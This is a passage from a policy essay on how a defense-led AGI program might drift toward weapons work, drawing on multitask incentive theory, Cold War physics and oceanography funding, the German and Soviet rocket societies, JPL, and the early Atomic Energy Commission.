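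But whoever grants access can also change it. Turning reactor fuel into bomb fuel takes centrifuges and time, whereas Anthropic can turn Fable into Mythos for a customer by removing safeguards. Because those safeguards sit outside the weights, anyone who stole the weights would get Mythos. The National Security Agency already uses Mythos, and the Pentagon wants to put new commercial models to work within 30 days of their release, so a military version may not lag far behind the civilian one. Governments can also take access away quickly. An export ban removed both models from the market soon after their June launch, and Fable 5 returned in July.

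In a defense-led program, the military would hold the unrestricted model and decide which civilians could use it. The military could move the whole program toward weapons by changing a list of permissions, without training a new model.

### What a weapon needs besides a model

General-purpose AI looks easier to keep apart from weapons that need much more than a model. To shoot down a drone, an air-defense unit needs radar or cameras, data on what hostile drones look like, a fast connection to a gun, and someone with the legal authority to fire. Companies that train general models usually have none of these, and armed forces already guard most of them.

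A state program could separate civilian and military work with a firewall, meaning a legal or organizational barrier. Civilian staff would train the general model, and a military office with its own budget, staff and network would connect it to sensors and weapons. Outsiders could then look for drift by tracking the size of the military office, even if they never learned what it built. The firewall could keep civilian staff from training the model to suit military needs, though the military could still use the model.

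The program could also withhold specialized models. A navy might train one on secret submarine recordings and never release it, while biologists and engineers used the general model freely. Anthropic's virus test is evidence against relying on this, because a general model beat specialized models without special training. However, the test covered only one simple trait of a virus, and a general model can learn a lot about biology from published work. It is unlikely to find much published work on the sound of a particular submarine, so the secret data would probably protect the navy's advantage better than the specialized design would.

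Cyber weapons are the hardest case, since an attacker needs little beyond a capable model, a computer and a connection to the target. Anthropic says its most capable models can carry out steps that include reconnaissance, finding flaws and moving between machines on a network. Civilian work develops much of the same skill. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of its code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. A model that can work through that much code is also well placed to look for flaws in it. For cyber weapons, legal authority may be the only item on the air-defense list that separates a civilian tool from a military one.

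### Electricity or uranium

Which historical comparison fits also depends on how much users must add to a model. Aschenbrenner compares AI to nuclear weapons, while his critics often compare it to electricity. Every tank and missile factory depends on electricity, but no government ran a secret project to control it. Armed forces bought electricity, steel and computers from industries that mostly served civilians. They kept only the last few steps of weapons production secret, since knowing how to run a power station is not enough to build a stealth bomber.

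On this view, a general model is an input that thousands of organizations combine with their own data and equipment. Armed forces would protect their data and plans, as they do now, and could leave the model to industry. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe develop a similar idea in *Engines of Power* (2023). They argue that technologies such as electricity change armed forces broadly but slowly, and that the countries with the strongest industries in the technology gain most, and they expect AI to follow this pattern.

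The electricity argument is strongest when raw models need a lot of help. In 2024, Aschenbrenner noted that GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of a set of real software problems, but 14 to 23% with other software built around it. Models have since come to need less help. Anthropic reported that earlier Claude models struggled with a Pokémon game even with elaborate supporting software, while Fable 5 finished it using little more than screenshots. Games and software are easier cases because a model can do the whole job on a computer, whereas military systems may also need hardware, such as radar, that a better model does not supply.

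AI also differs from electricity in that a spy could copy a model that cost billions of dollars to train. Training is a bottleneck that governments can monitor, like uranium enrichment, because it requires huge numbers of advanced chips. A government might therefore guard a model as closely as a nuclear secret even if people used it as widely as electricity.

If AGI is like enriched uranium, a government would want to own the model, restrict who works on it and approve each civilian use. The program could then drift toward weapons through changes in access alone, without any change in its budget. If AGI is like electricity, the government may not need an AGI program, since the defense ministry can be one customer among many. The ministry's spending on weapons would appear in its own contracts, where legislators could see it grow. A secret program would also hold back the civilian industries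 that Ding and Dafoe consider the source of military strength, an argument close to Chessen and Martell's objection.

A government could also have security agencies protect the weights while a civilian agency decides who uses the model and for what. This would address Aschenbrenner's worry about spies without giving the armed forces control of the program's goals. This split would work best for weapons that depend on hardware and secret data, and worst for cyber operations, where the security agencies guarding the model would also have the most immediate use for it.

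## How military money and measurable goals shift a research agenda

Even if a civilian agency decides who may use an AI model, whoever pays the researchers who build it can influence what they work on. A defense ministry can shrink a civilian project without canceling it by offering researchers more money to work on something else. Economists have worked out when such offers draw effort away from other work, and historians have argued for decades about whether this happened in American science during the Cold War.

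### The two-task model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the tested skills. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher went further and gave students the test answers.

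In this theory, a worker puts more effort into each task until the reward for a little more effort equals its extra cost. A simple case is a laboratory that does both civilian and weapons research. It puts effort e1 into civilian work and e2 into weapons, and earns rewards of a1 and a2 per unit of effort. Suppose its costs are:

½(e1² + e2²) + g·e1·e2

The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the two tasks affect each other. If g is zero, they are independent. If g is positive, they compete for the same people and machines, so more of one makes the other costlier. The laboratory does best when a1 = e1 + g·e2 and a2 = e2 + g·e1, which gives:

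e1 = (a1 − g·a2) / (1 − g²)

e2 = (a2 − g·a1) / (1 − g²)

If g = 0.5 and both rewards start at 0.6, civilian effort and weapons effort are each (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.75 = 0.4. Then the military raises its reward to 1.

| Civilian reward | Weapons reward | Civilian effort | Weapons effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Civilian effort falls by two-thirds even though the civilian sponsor offers the same reward as before. That sponsor would have to raise its reward to 0.8 to restore the original effort. If the military raised its reward to 1.2 and the civilian sponsor kept its reward the same, civilian work would stop.

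The sign of g matters as much as the rewards. If g is −0.5, work on each task makes the other easier, and the same increase in the military reward raises civilian effort from 1.2 to 1.47. For instance, a laboratory that builds a better computer for a missile program may also improve its weather forecasts.

Measurement matters because a sponsor can reward only what it can observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if a sponsor values both weapons and civilian work but can't measure the civilian work, it should pay less for the weapons work. Suppose a unit of either is worth 1 to the sponsor, each extra unit of weapons work displaces half a unit of civilian work, and the scientists care enough about civilian research to do some of it unrewarded. Leaving out risk, the formula gives a weapons reward of 0.5, half of what the work is worth. In more extreme cases, the best contract is a fixed salary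 with no reward for results. Another remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, which is an economic argument for the firewall between civilian and military staff.

The two-task model leaves out several features of real programs. It gives the laboratory a fixed capacity, but a rich sponsor can train new scientists and build new laboratories. The sponsor in the last example values both tasks, but a defense ministry may care little about the civilian one and welcome the shift. The calculation also covers only a single choice of effort. Over ten years, researchers who work on weapons become better at it and pass those skills on to students, so a temporary raise could have lasting effects. Nobody has measured g for an AI laboratory.

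### Agencies with several goals

The theory also applies to government, with some adjustments. In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Biber (2009) argues that agencies systematically neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with easily measured ones. His main example is the US Forest Service, which must provide timber, grazing, recreation, clean water and wildlife from the same land. Some observers accuse it of putting timber first.

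This can happen without bad faith. Biber points out that an agency can share all of Congress's goals and still neglect some if Congress is unsure that the agency shares them and judges it by what Congress can see. The agency could try to develop better measures, but habit and the professional outlook of its staff often get in the way, and some goals are too subjective to measure.

Biber also warns against applying the theory too literally. Congress cannot pay an agency by the unit. It can call hearings, change budgets or alter an agency's powers, and the President can remove appointees, but these tools are slow and much cruder than a salary. Numbers like those in the table therefore show the direction of the pressure but not how far an agency would move.

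In a defense-led AGI program, some measurable goals would be civilian. Engineers can test in an afternoon how well an AI model finds vehicles in drone video, while a tutoring system's effect on children might take years to appear. But protein shape predictions are also easy to score, and deterrence, perhaps the broadest military goal, is among the hardest things to measure because nobody can count the attacks a rival decided against. A preference for measurable goals would therefore favor work that has a good test, whether or not it is military. Military funding is a stronger reason to expect drift toward weapons.

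### Physicists and their patrons after 1945

Military agencies paid for most American physics after the Second World War. Kaiser (2020), using figures compiled by Paul Forman, says funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in about 15 years. In 1949, 96% of the money for basic research in university physics came from defense-related agencies. By 1954 the share was 98%, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF) in between.

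Forman argued in 1987 that military money had shifted physics away from understanding nature and toward devices the military could use. According to Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, Forman thought physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy" and were "far more used by than using American society".

Three years later, the historian Daniel Kevles disagreed. He accepted that the military was the dominant patron but held that physicists had kept control of their own aims. In *Cold war and hot physics*, he described a field that flourished under defense funding, both in particle physics and in areas of direct military interest such as microelectronics. In his view the field diversified, and most physicists welcomed it. He also questioned whether a historian can say physics was distorted, since that requires knowing what physicists would otherwise have done.

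The funding shares are weaker evidence for Forman's argument than they seem. They include money from the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons that also funded huge particle accelerators with no obvious military use. The shares also don't show who chose the research questions.

The history of one of those accelerators offers some support to each side. By the mid-1950s, Stanford physicists had built four electron accelerators with money from the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Navy's funder of outside science. Robert Hofstadter used one of them for experiments on how electrons scatter, and won a Nobel Prize in 1961. In April 1957 the Stanford group asked three agencies to fund a two-mile-long machine that would cost $78 million. Wang found that the proposal offered little justification beyond the machine's value to particle physics. After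 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October, presidential advisers backed the machine partly for national prestige. In 1959 Eisenhower announced that he would ask Congress for $100 million.

The physicists chose the research, as Kevles would expect, but they got the machine because of competition with the Soviet Union. A military sponsor can also leave researchers freer than a civilian one. The Stanford group privately preferred the Navy to the Atomic Energy Commission, which scientists criticized for red tape and micromanagement.

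Some of the best evidence against Forman comes from the field he mainly studied, quantum electronics, which includes the laser. Physicists who worked on military devices there were also pursuing fundamental questions, according to *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), which draws on their papers. The Defense Department funded the basic research behind the laser, and *The Laser*, a slide made by an association of research universities (AAU) to promote basic research funding, lists the DVD player among the later results. But individual physicists could have kept their interests while the field as a whole grew fastest where devices were wanted, which would fit both the 2006 findings and a weaker version of Forman's claim.

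Growth also helps explain why so few physicists complained. Kaiser notes that physics doctorates grew twice as fast as doctorates in all other fields combined, and that the number of departments granting them doubled after Sputnik. In the two-task model, a laboratory of fixed size must give up some civilian work to do more for the military. American physics was adding laboratories, so it could do more of both kinds of work.

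### What the Navy wanted to know about the ocean

Oceanography is a better test because the field was very small before the Navy funded it. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, one of the two main American centers, paid for its first expedition in 1940 with a $10,000 grant. Submarine warfare then made the deep sea a military concern, which brought in more funding.

The historian Naomi Oreskes examined the result in a 2021 book based largely on institutional archives. In a review that shares the book's title, *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge sort her evidence into several kinds of influence, beginning with influence over priorities. In the early 1960s, scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts revolted against what they saw as the Navy's excessive hold on their work. They asked the trustees to seek the director's resignation, without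 success. Marine biology meanwhile received little attention, so few people studied how the Navy's equipment harmed sea animals. This gap became a problem in the 1990s for physical oceanographers who wanted to measure ocean warming with underwater sound, because public opposition forced them to investigate the effect on marine mammals first.

Military problems also led to discoveries. Sonar operators had trouble with the thermocline, the layer where water temperature changes quickly with depth, because it interferes with sound. Work on that problem drew Henry Stommel's attention to the thermocline, which others studying deep currents had ignored, and it became the basis of an influential theory of deep ocean circulation.

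Secrecy did more obvious damage. The Navy classified detailed measurements of the seafloor, and Oreskes argues that this slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates. Oceanographers got around the rules by publishing maps that showed only the seafloor's general shape. Scientists without clearances never saw the details, so they could not ask questions about them.

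*Alvin*, a small submarine that carries scientists to the deep sea, spent its first years in the 1960s on salvage, acoustics and other naval needs. Other agencies then began funding it, and according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*, the change in funding helped make possible the discovery of hot springs on the seafloor and the animals living around them.

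A fair objection is that every funder has to choose, and that the Navy's choices made oceanography much larger than it would otherwise have been. Most of the oceanographers interviewed for the ONR's history in 2000 praised its support for basic research. But the Navy commissioned those interviews, and Watkins and Ohnesorge draw a more general warning from Oreskes, that scientists who depend on one patron may misdescribe its influence, sometimes to themselves. Oreskes's evidence that the Navy shaped which questions oceanographers asked seems strong. The evidence that they would have learned more with a different patron is weaker, because there was hardly any other patron to compare in the 1940s and 1950s.

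### Defense money with open, civilian results

The Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, funded university science most broadly in its first years, before the National Science Foundation existed. In his 1990 history of the office, Harvey Sapolsky attributes this breadth partly to how few Navy officials were paying attention. If he is right, the researchers' freedom depended partly on senior officers not noticing the program, and they would be unlikely to overlook an AGI program that spent tens of billions of dollars a year.

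The ARPANET had a more durable basis because the armed forces and the universities both needed to move data reliably between different machines, so improvements for one usually helped the other. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) built it to let the researchers it funded share expensive computers, and connected the first two sites, in California, in October 1969. ARPA kept funding the network after Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which tried to limit the Pentagon to research with a direct military connection. In 1983 the Defense Department moved its operational sites to a separate network, and an NSF-funded network eventually replaced the research side. ARPA's money influenced computer science by drawing talented people into networking, but in this case it did not steer the field toward weapons.

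GPS is a different kind of counterexample because its agenda stayed military. Civilians benefited through decisions about access, starting in 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course and President Reagan promised that civilians could use the system. The government completed the change in 2000, when it stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal. Sharing GPS was easier because its satellites broadcast to everyone at once, so additional users cost the military nothing. An AI model needs chips for every user, so civilian and military users would compete for them in a shortage.

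These counter-cases are famous successes, and a defense project that abandoned its civilian goals in secret would not be among them. They show that defense projects can produce open results, but not how often they do.

### When money moves the agenda

Military money changed the research agenda most where scientists had no other source of funding. The scientists who rebelled at Woods Hole had little leverage against a director who depended on the Navy, while research with the submersible *Alvin* broadened once other agencies paid for it. The Stanford physicists could approach three sponsors, although the Atomic Energy Commission could block a project that the other two could not afford without it.

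What the sponsor paid for also mattered. When the Navy backed able people and let them pick their topics, as it did at Stanford, they mostly did the physics they wanted, but when it paid for a mission, such as salvage, the mission came first. Secrecy made either arrangement worse because it kept outsiders from using the results or noticing what was missing. Growing budgets could hide a shift for years, since new military work need not displace existing projects. Any displaced projects become visible when budgets stop rising.

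A defense-led AGI program would probably have both kinds of task in the two-task model. Training a general AI model serves everyone, so more military money for it could help civilian users, as military funding of the ARPANET did. Adapting that AI model to particular uses takes scarce senior researchers and chips, so a higher reward for military uses would pull effort away from uses in hospitals and schools.

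The number of sponsors may matter even more. Private investors and customers currently pay for most frontier AI, so a researcher who dislikes military priorities can find work elsewhere. If a government merged the leading companies into one project, as Aschenbrenner predicted, most of those alternatives would disappear, and AI researchers would be in much the same position as the oceanographers of the 1950s.

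## How the German and Soviet armies absorbed the early rocket societies

Rocket enthusiasts of the early 1930s had even fewer potential funders than the oceanographers. The most active groups in Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to fly to other planets, but by the end of the decade many of their best engineers were working on weapons. A group in California also took army money, but it later became part of a civilian space agency.

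### The Berlin rocket field

A small group of engineers and teachers founded Germany's Society for Space Travel in Breslau in mid-1927. They wanted to pay for experiments by Hermann Oberth, a leading theorist of spaceflight, and their charter looked forward to spacecraft that would travel to the stars. By September 1929 the society had 870 members. It then stopped publishing its journal to save money for experiments and lost more than 600 members, many of whom lived too far from Berlin to watch a launch.

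In September 1930 two members, Rudolf Nebel and Klaus Riedel, took over an abandoned army garrison in northern Berlin at a nominal rent and called it the Raketenflugplatz, or rocket airfield. Nebel was a poor engineer but very good at getting things for free. He once persuaded a Siemens director to give him welding wire, then traded it to a workshop for a welder's labor. About 15 unemployed craftsmen lived on the site and worked for little or no pay. By May 1932 the group had flown 87 rockets and run more than 270 ground tests. Its best rockets climbed about 1.5 km.

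The Depression supplied this free labor, but it also ruined the donors. The most generous, the manufacturer Hugo Hückel, stopped sending his 500 marks a month in 1932. Membership fell below 300. After a rocket landed on a police building, the police had also required a special permit for any rocket heavier than 5 kg.

### The Army's offer

The German army's interest in rockets began with Karl Becker, an ordnance officer who had studied ballistics, as the historian Neufeld explains in *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995). The Treaty of Versailles, which limited German weapons after the First World War, did not mention rockets. This omission was convenient for the army, but it was already evading the treaty and would probably have wanted rockets anyway.

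In December 1930 ordnance officials approved the equivalent of $50,000 a year for rocket work. Becker, who insisted on secrecy, assigned Walter Dornberger, an artillery captain, to develop solid-fuel rockets that could saturate an area 5 to 6 miles away and a liquid-fuel rocket that would carry more than any artillery shell, farther than any gun could fire.

The amateurs were working with much smaller sums:

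| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hückel's donations | 500 marks a month, or 6,000 a year |
| Army payment for a demonstration, 1932 | 1,360 marks, if the rocket worked |
| City of Magdeburg and other sponsors, 1933 | 25,000 marks promised, 3,200 paid |
| The Army's own rocket program | About 210,000 marks a year |

(The last figure converts $50,000 at the 1930 rate of about 4.2 marks to the dollar.)

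The Army was spending about 35 times as much as Hückel gave, but at first it achieved little. It paid an industrial gas company for a small engine that produced 20 kg of thrust, but the engine and its tanks weighed about 180 kg. It also secretly paid individual inventors, without success.

In the spring of 1932 Becker, Dornberger and a colleague visited the rocket field in civilian clothes. They wanted measurements, such as how an engine's thrust changed over time and how much fuel it burned per second. The amateurs had few instruments and could not provide these measurements. Nebel arranged a demonstration at Kummersdorf, the Army's firing range south of Berlin, without telling the society's board. Dornberger remembered it as being in August, but *Endlich verortet*, a German study of the test site, dates it to June 22, 1932. By Dornberger's account the rocket rose about 30 meters, swerved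 sideways and crashed in a forest.

Becker was still willing to pay for serious work if it was done in secret on Army land. Nebel refused these terms. Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old student who had helped with the demonstration and had impressed Dornberger more than any other member, accepted them and started at Kummersdorf that autumn. The Army had turned down the society as a whole, but it also paid for von Braun's doctorate, which he finished in 1934 with a thesis on liquid-fuel engines.

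### The end of private rocketry in Germany

The society collapsed within about a year of von Braun's departure, but the Army was only partly responsible. Nebel had promised the city of Magdeburg that he would launch a man in a rocket in June 1933. The scheme's promoter hoped the flight would prove that people live on the inside of a hollow Earth. The team launched only an unmanned prototype, which landed on its belly about 300 meters from its launch rack. The society's leaders expelled Nebel and took him to court, and by the end of 1933 they had run out of money and patience. They moved the remaining members into a different association in January 1934. The rocket field closed that summer when Nebel could not pay a 1,600-mark bill for leaking faucets.

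By then the Nazi government was making it hard for anyone to start again. It banned private rocket manufacture and experiments. Friedrich Sander, who made rockets for rescuing people at sea, received a four-year prison sentence after selling a large order of them to Italy. In Hanover, the Gestapo warned a young enthusiast named Albert Pullenberg to stop his launches. He carried on until 1937, then took an engineering degree on Dornberger's advice and joined the Army's program in 1939.

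Censorship was less complete than some of the rocketeers later claimed. Willy Ley, the society's vice president, said that the Propaganda Ministry had forbidden newspapers to print the word "rocket". A former newspaper editor remembered a milder order that required censors to approve such stories in advance. Historians have not found the original order. Magazines about space travel kept appearing, one until 1943. The restrictions on the press seem to have applied mainly to military rockets, so Germans could still read about space travel, although they could not legally build their own rocket engines.

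Several of the Berlin engineers spent the mid-1930s at Siemens, working on aircraft autopilots. One of them, Herbert Schaefer, described this as being in cold storage until the Army had room for them. The Army opened its rocket center at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in 1937, and Riedel and at least three other former members soon moved there. The center developed the V-2, a 14-meter missile with a range of 320 km, which first flew successfully on October 3, 1942. According to the National WWII Museum, Germany began firing V-2s at enemy cities on September 8, 1944.

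The V-2 did little for Germany's war effort. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the Army built enough V-2s to outshine the air force, but too few to be militarily useful. Neufeld's history covers the SS's growing domination of the program and its use of slave labor.

### How much the Germans chose

Von Braun said afterwards that the Army's money and facilities had seemed "the only practical approach to space travel", and that nobody in the group had foreseen the destruction rockets would cause. The first claim is believable, since the society was nearly bankrupt. The second is harder to accept because Becker and Dornberger were artillery officers who demanded secrecy, and Nebel had been telling potential sponsors for some time that the work served national defense.

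Others chose differently while they still could, including Ley, who emigrated. In 1934 the government offered the society's successor research money on condition that the results remained secret and belonged to the state. The association turned it down. One member, Dr. Steinitz, said they refused because they expected the work to lead to weapons, but his account survives only in a letter by a British enthusiast. The members kept their freedom after refusing but had to give up rockets.

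In Germany, the rocket enthusiasts needed money, and only the Army could provide it. The Army insisted on secrecy, and the state then made independent work illegal, so anyone who had held out could return to rocketry only through the Army. The society collapsed before it could drift toward weapons, and its members moved to a program that had been military from the start.

### GIRD and the Gas Dynamics Laboratory

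The Soviet Union had a military rocket laboratory before it had rocket clubs. Nikolai Tikhomirov, a chemical engineer, began developing solid-fuel artillery rockets in Moscow in 1921 with state support. RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet rocketry, reports that his laboratory moved to Leningrad in 1925 and became the Gas Dynamics Laboratory in 1928, under a research committee of the country's top military council.

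The Moscow enthusiasts organized in September 1931 as the Group for the Study of Reactive Motion, or GIRD from its Russian initials. Their founder, Friedrich Tsander, was an engineer who greeted colleagues with "Onward to Mars!" and had named his children Mercury and Astra. GIRD belonged to Osoaviakhim, a mass organization that taught young people gliding, civil defense and how to use a machine gun, and that in November 1931 promised Tsander 1,000 rubles to develop a rocket engine for an airplane. The group worked in a former wine cellar. Members joked that GIRD stood for a group of engineers working for nothing, and some sold family valuables to pay for parts.

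Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the general in charge of the Red Army's weapons, already supervised the Gas Dynamics Laboratory. In February 1932 he called a meeting of military commanders and rocket enthusiasts to discuss merging it with GIRD. Tsander and Sergei Korolev, a young aircraft engineer who soon became GIRD's head, were in favor. GIRD's Leningrad branch wrote to Tukhachevsky in April to support the plan, and at some point he granted the branch 15,000 rubles. By August the Red Army was also helping to fund the Moscow group.

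GIRD's engineers launched their first rocket on August 17, 1933, and it reached about 400 meters. Tsander had died of typhus that March. On September 21 Tukhachevsky signed the decree that merged GIRD and the Gas Dynamics Laboratory into the Reactive Scientific Research Institute. A second decree, on October 31, placed the institute under the commissariat for heavy industry, as RussianSpaceWeb's *History of the Rocket Research Institute, RNII* records.

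### From Mars to artillery

The army formally handed the institute to heavy industry after 40 days, but heavy industry also made the army's weapons. The institute's first director, Ivan Kleimenov, came from the military Gas Dynamics Laboratory and thought solid-fuel artillery rockets were the most urgent task. His deputy, Korolev, disagreed, and Kleimenov demoted him to head of the winged missile section. Some of the laboratory's veterans regarded the former amateurs as crackpots.

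In May 1935 Kleimenov divided the institute into four departments, which worked on solid-fuel missiles, launchers for them, rockets to help military aircraft take off, and liquid-fuel missiles. None had spaceflight as its purpose. This was mission drift if GIRD's aims count as part of the institute's founding purpose, though the general who arranged the merger had wanted weapons all along.

The Soviet army's interests sometimes favored liquid-fuel rockets, the kind that spaceflight would need. In August 1935 Tukhachevsky set up a separate bureau for rockets that burned liquid oxygen because he thought the institute was neglecting them. Artillery officials closed it in 1939. A few GIRD members who had stayed out of the merger kept building rockets and ramjets under Osoaviakhim until the late 1930s. The Soviet Union absorbed its rocket clubs mainly by merging them into a better-funded institute,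 without a ban as complete as Germany's.

Korolev adapted to the new priorities, at least in public. In a 1934 book he urged Soviet engineers to develop guided missiles, and the next year he told a popular science writer that "lunar fantasies" in the press were making it harder to win support for rockets. He also kept proposing rocket planes for high-altitude research. *The Red Rockets' Glare* (Siddiqi, 2010) describes Soviet enthusiasts as carefully balancing secret work on rockets with public talk about space. Korolev could therefore have kept his original goal while nearly everything he built was military, and an outsider looking only at the institute's projects would not have known.

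The rocket institute's dependence on one powerful patron became deadly in 1937. Stalin's secret police arrested Tukhachevsky on May 22 and shot him three weeks later, and suspicion spread to people who had worked with him. The police shot Kleimenov and his deputy, Georgi Langemak, in January 1938, then arrested Valentin Glushko, the institute's leading engine designer, in March and Korolev in June. A court sentenced Korolev to ten years of forced labor, and he was sent to a gold mine in the Arctic. His camp held 600 prisoners when he arrived, and only 200 of them were still alive when he left a few months later. He spent most of the war in prison design bureaus, and from late 1942 he worked with Glushko on rockets to boost aircraft.

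Military funding had tied the rocket engineers to a general whose associates were now in danger, though it did not cause the purges, since they reached almost every part of Soviet society. After the arrests, the institute concentrated on solid-fuel rockets and launchers, including those that became the Katyusha, the truck-mounted rocket launcher of the Second World War.

### The Caltech group's way out

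Frank Malina, a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), tested his group's first rocket motor in a dry riverbed near campus in 1936. His adviser, Theodore von Kármán, then got Army money for rockets that would help heavy aircraft take off, according to the Keck Institute for Space Studies' *Caltech and JPL*. The group took the name Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in 1943 and reorganized under that name in November 1944. After the war it developed guided missiles for the Army, which owned the site while Caltech ran the laboratory.

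Up to this point the American story resembles the German one, and JPL worked with von Braun, who had moved to the US Army's missile center in Alabama. In 1954 the two teams proposed launching a satellite, but the government chose a rival project called Vanguard. According to the California Military Museum, the teams instead made three flights with a Jupiter-C rocket for a classified project on how objects survive reentry into the atmosphere. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, they used a spare Jupiter-C to launch Explorer 1, the first American satellite, on the night of January 31, 1958.

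JPL's director, William Pickering, then pushed to move the laboratory into space exploration. He doubted that a small nonprofit laboratory could keep up with the aviation companies entering the missile business, but thought its links to Caltech's scientists would be an advantage in space research. He persuaded the Army and President Eisenhower, and on December 3, 1958, JPL moved from the Army to NASA, which Congress had created that year. Caltech continued to run the laboratory, so most of the staff could move to space work and keep the same employer.

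JPL moved from weapons work to NASA only partly out of idealism. Its managers expected to lose ground in weapons, and NASA had just been created with a large budget for something they did well. Kleimenov's engineers had no comparable agency to join. Pickering also had more to offer in 1958 than Nebel did in 1932, partly because the Army had spent years paying for the necessary rockets.

Von Braun's and Korolev's rockets did reach space, which is an argument for military funding. Korolev's team launched Sputnik on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile, and von Braun later led the development of the rocket that carried Apollo astronauts to the moon. The amateur clubs, whose rockets never got far above a kilometer, would probably have taken much longer. But prisoners died building V-2s, the missiles themselves killed people, and neither engineer could have known in 1933 that a civilian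 space program would follow.

### Well-funded AI companies

Today's leading AI companies, like the rocket clubs, know more about building their technology than the government does. Unlike Nebel, who had almost nothing to sell, they have paying customers and investors, so a defense ministry could not easily offer one of them 35 times its existing budget. It would also struggle to recruit researchers the way the Army recruited von Braun, who left for better equipment, because the best-equipped AI laboratories are private. A researcher would usually have to give up computing power to join a government team.

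The later steps in the German sequence do not depend on the companies being poor. Pullenberg could raise money by charging admission to launches, but that was of little use once the state banned private rocket experiments. A government could similarly restrict the training of frontier models, and large data centers are much harder to hide than a shed near Hanover airport. Revenue alone would not protect American companies, though they have courts, legislators and lobbyists to defend them, which Pullenberg did not.

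Their funding could also become less secure. The Berlin group lost its steady donor in a financial crisis. Suppose an AI company earns $20 billion a year from civilian customers and $1 billion, about 5% of its revenue, from the military. If a crash cut civilian revenue to $5 billion, the military share would rise to about 17%, and investors might stop covering the losses. The defense ministry would have gained influence over the company without spending more. It could gain much more by offering a rescue, especially if the terms included secrecy.

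JPL's experience suggests that a second public patron would help in a funding crisis. A science agency with enough money to buy computing power and hire whole teams would give a struggling company an alternative to the military. The agency would have to exist before the crisis, since von Braun signed with the Army within months of Hückel's last payment.

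## Weapons production and civilian missions inside the Atomic Energy Commission

A civilian agency may not spend its money mainly on civilian work. The closest American precedent for a civilian agency in charge of a strategic technology is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the Manhattan Project's plants, laboratories and bombs on January 1, 1947. Over the next 28 years, the AEC built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. It also shipped radioactive materials to hospitals, paid for much of American particle physics and helped start the nuclear power industry.

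### The 1946 Act

In late 1945 the War Department backed an atomic energy bill that many scientists opposed. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, civilians would normally have held the two most powerful posts under the bill, but the President could have appointed military officers after declaring a security threat. Scientists at several Manhattan Project laboratories also found the bill vague about peaceful uses. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, supported it anyway. In a 1954 letter, *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols*, he said he had wanted a quick interim replacement for the wartime administration.

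Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Under the act, the President appointed five commissioners with Senate approval and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, meaning the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the plants that made it. Private companies could run those plants under contract but could not own them. Passing on nuclear secrets could be punished by death.

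The armed forces kept a formal role. An officer had to head the Commission's weapons division, and the Commission had to consult a Military Liaison Committee of Army and Navy representatives in advance on bombs, nuclear material for military research and weapons secrets. If the committee objected to a decision, it could ask the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy to take the matter to the President. The law also created a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians to advise on science and technology, but gave them no similar way to appeal to the President.

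The President had to decide at least once a year how much fissionable material the Commission would make, and separately had to approve its production of weapons. This was civilian control at the highest level, but it meant the commissioners did not decide how much of their main product to make.

Congress also ranked the Commission's purposes, directing that atomic energy improve public welfare "so far as practicable", subject to the "paramount objective" of defense and security. It kept that ranking when it rewrote the law in 1954. Putting weapons first was therefore consistent with the Commission's stated purpose, so the AEC is an awkward example of mission drift. It is better evidence on whether civilian leadership can protect civilian work when the law ranks defense higher.

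### An almost empty arsenal

The Senate did not confirm the commissioners until April 9, 1947, by 50 votes to 31. By then they had found that the country had far fewer bombs than most people assumed. Robert Bacher, the only physicist among them, had checked the stockpile that winter, and the Commission reported to President Truman on April 3 (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972, *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history). None of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that knew how to assemble them had broken up, and the military had not finished training replacements. Figures declassified later put the 1947 stockpile at 13 weapons.

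The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. In testimony reproduced in the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*, Oppenheimer recalled that the members had decided early on, without debate and "with some melancholy", that the Commission's principal job was to provide "good atomic weapons and many atomic weapons".

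Oppenheimer said this in 1954 to a board deciding whether he was a security risk, so he had a reason to stress his early support for weapons. But the Commission's actions fit his account. It rebuilt Los Alamos, which had lost many of its scientists after the war, and in spring 1948 it tested three new bomb designs in the Pacific. One released 49 kilotons, compared with 12.5 for the Hiroshima bomb. By 1949 the stockpile had grown to about 170 weapons.

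Civilians set these priorities before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The commissioners did not simply defer to the officers who had run the Manhattan Project. Hewlett and Duncan record that they asked for General Leslie Groves, the project's wartime head, to be replaced on the Military Liaison Committee. He left in February 1948, and Kenneth Nichols, his former deputy, succeeded him.

### The hydrogen bomb

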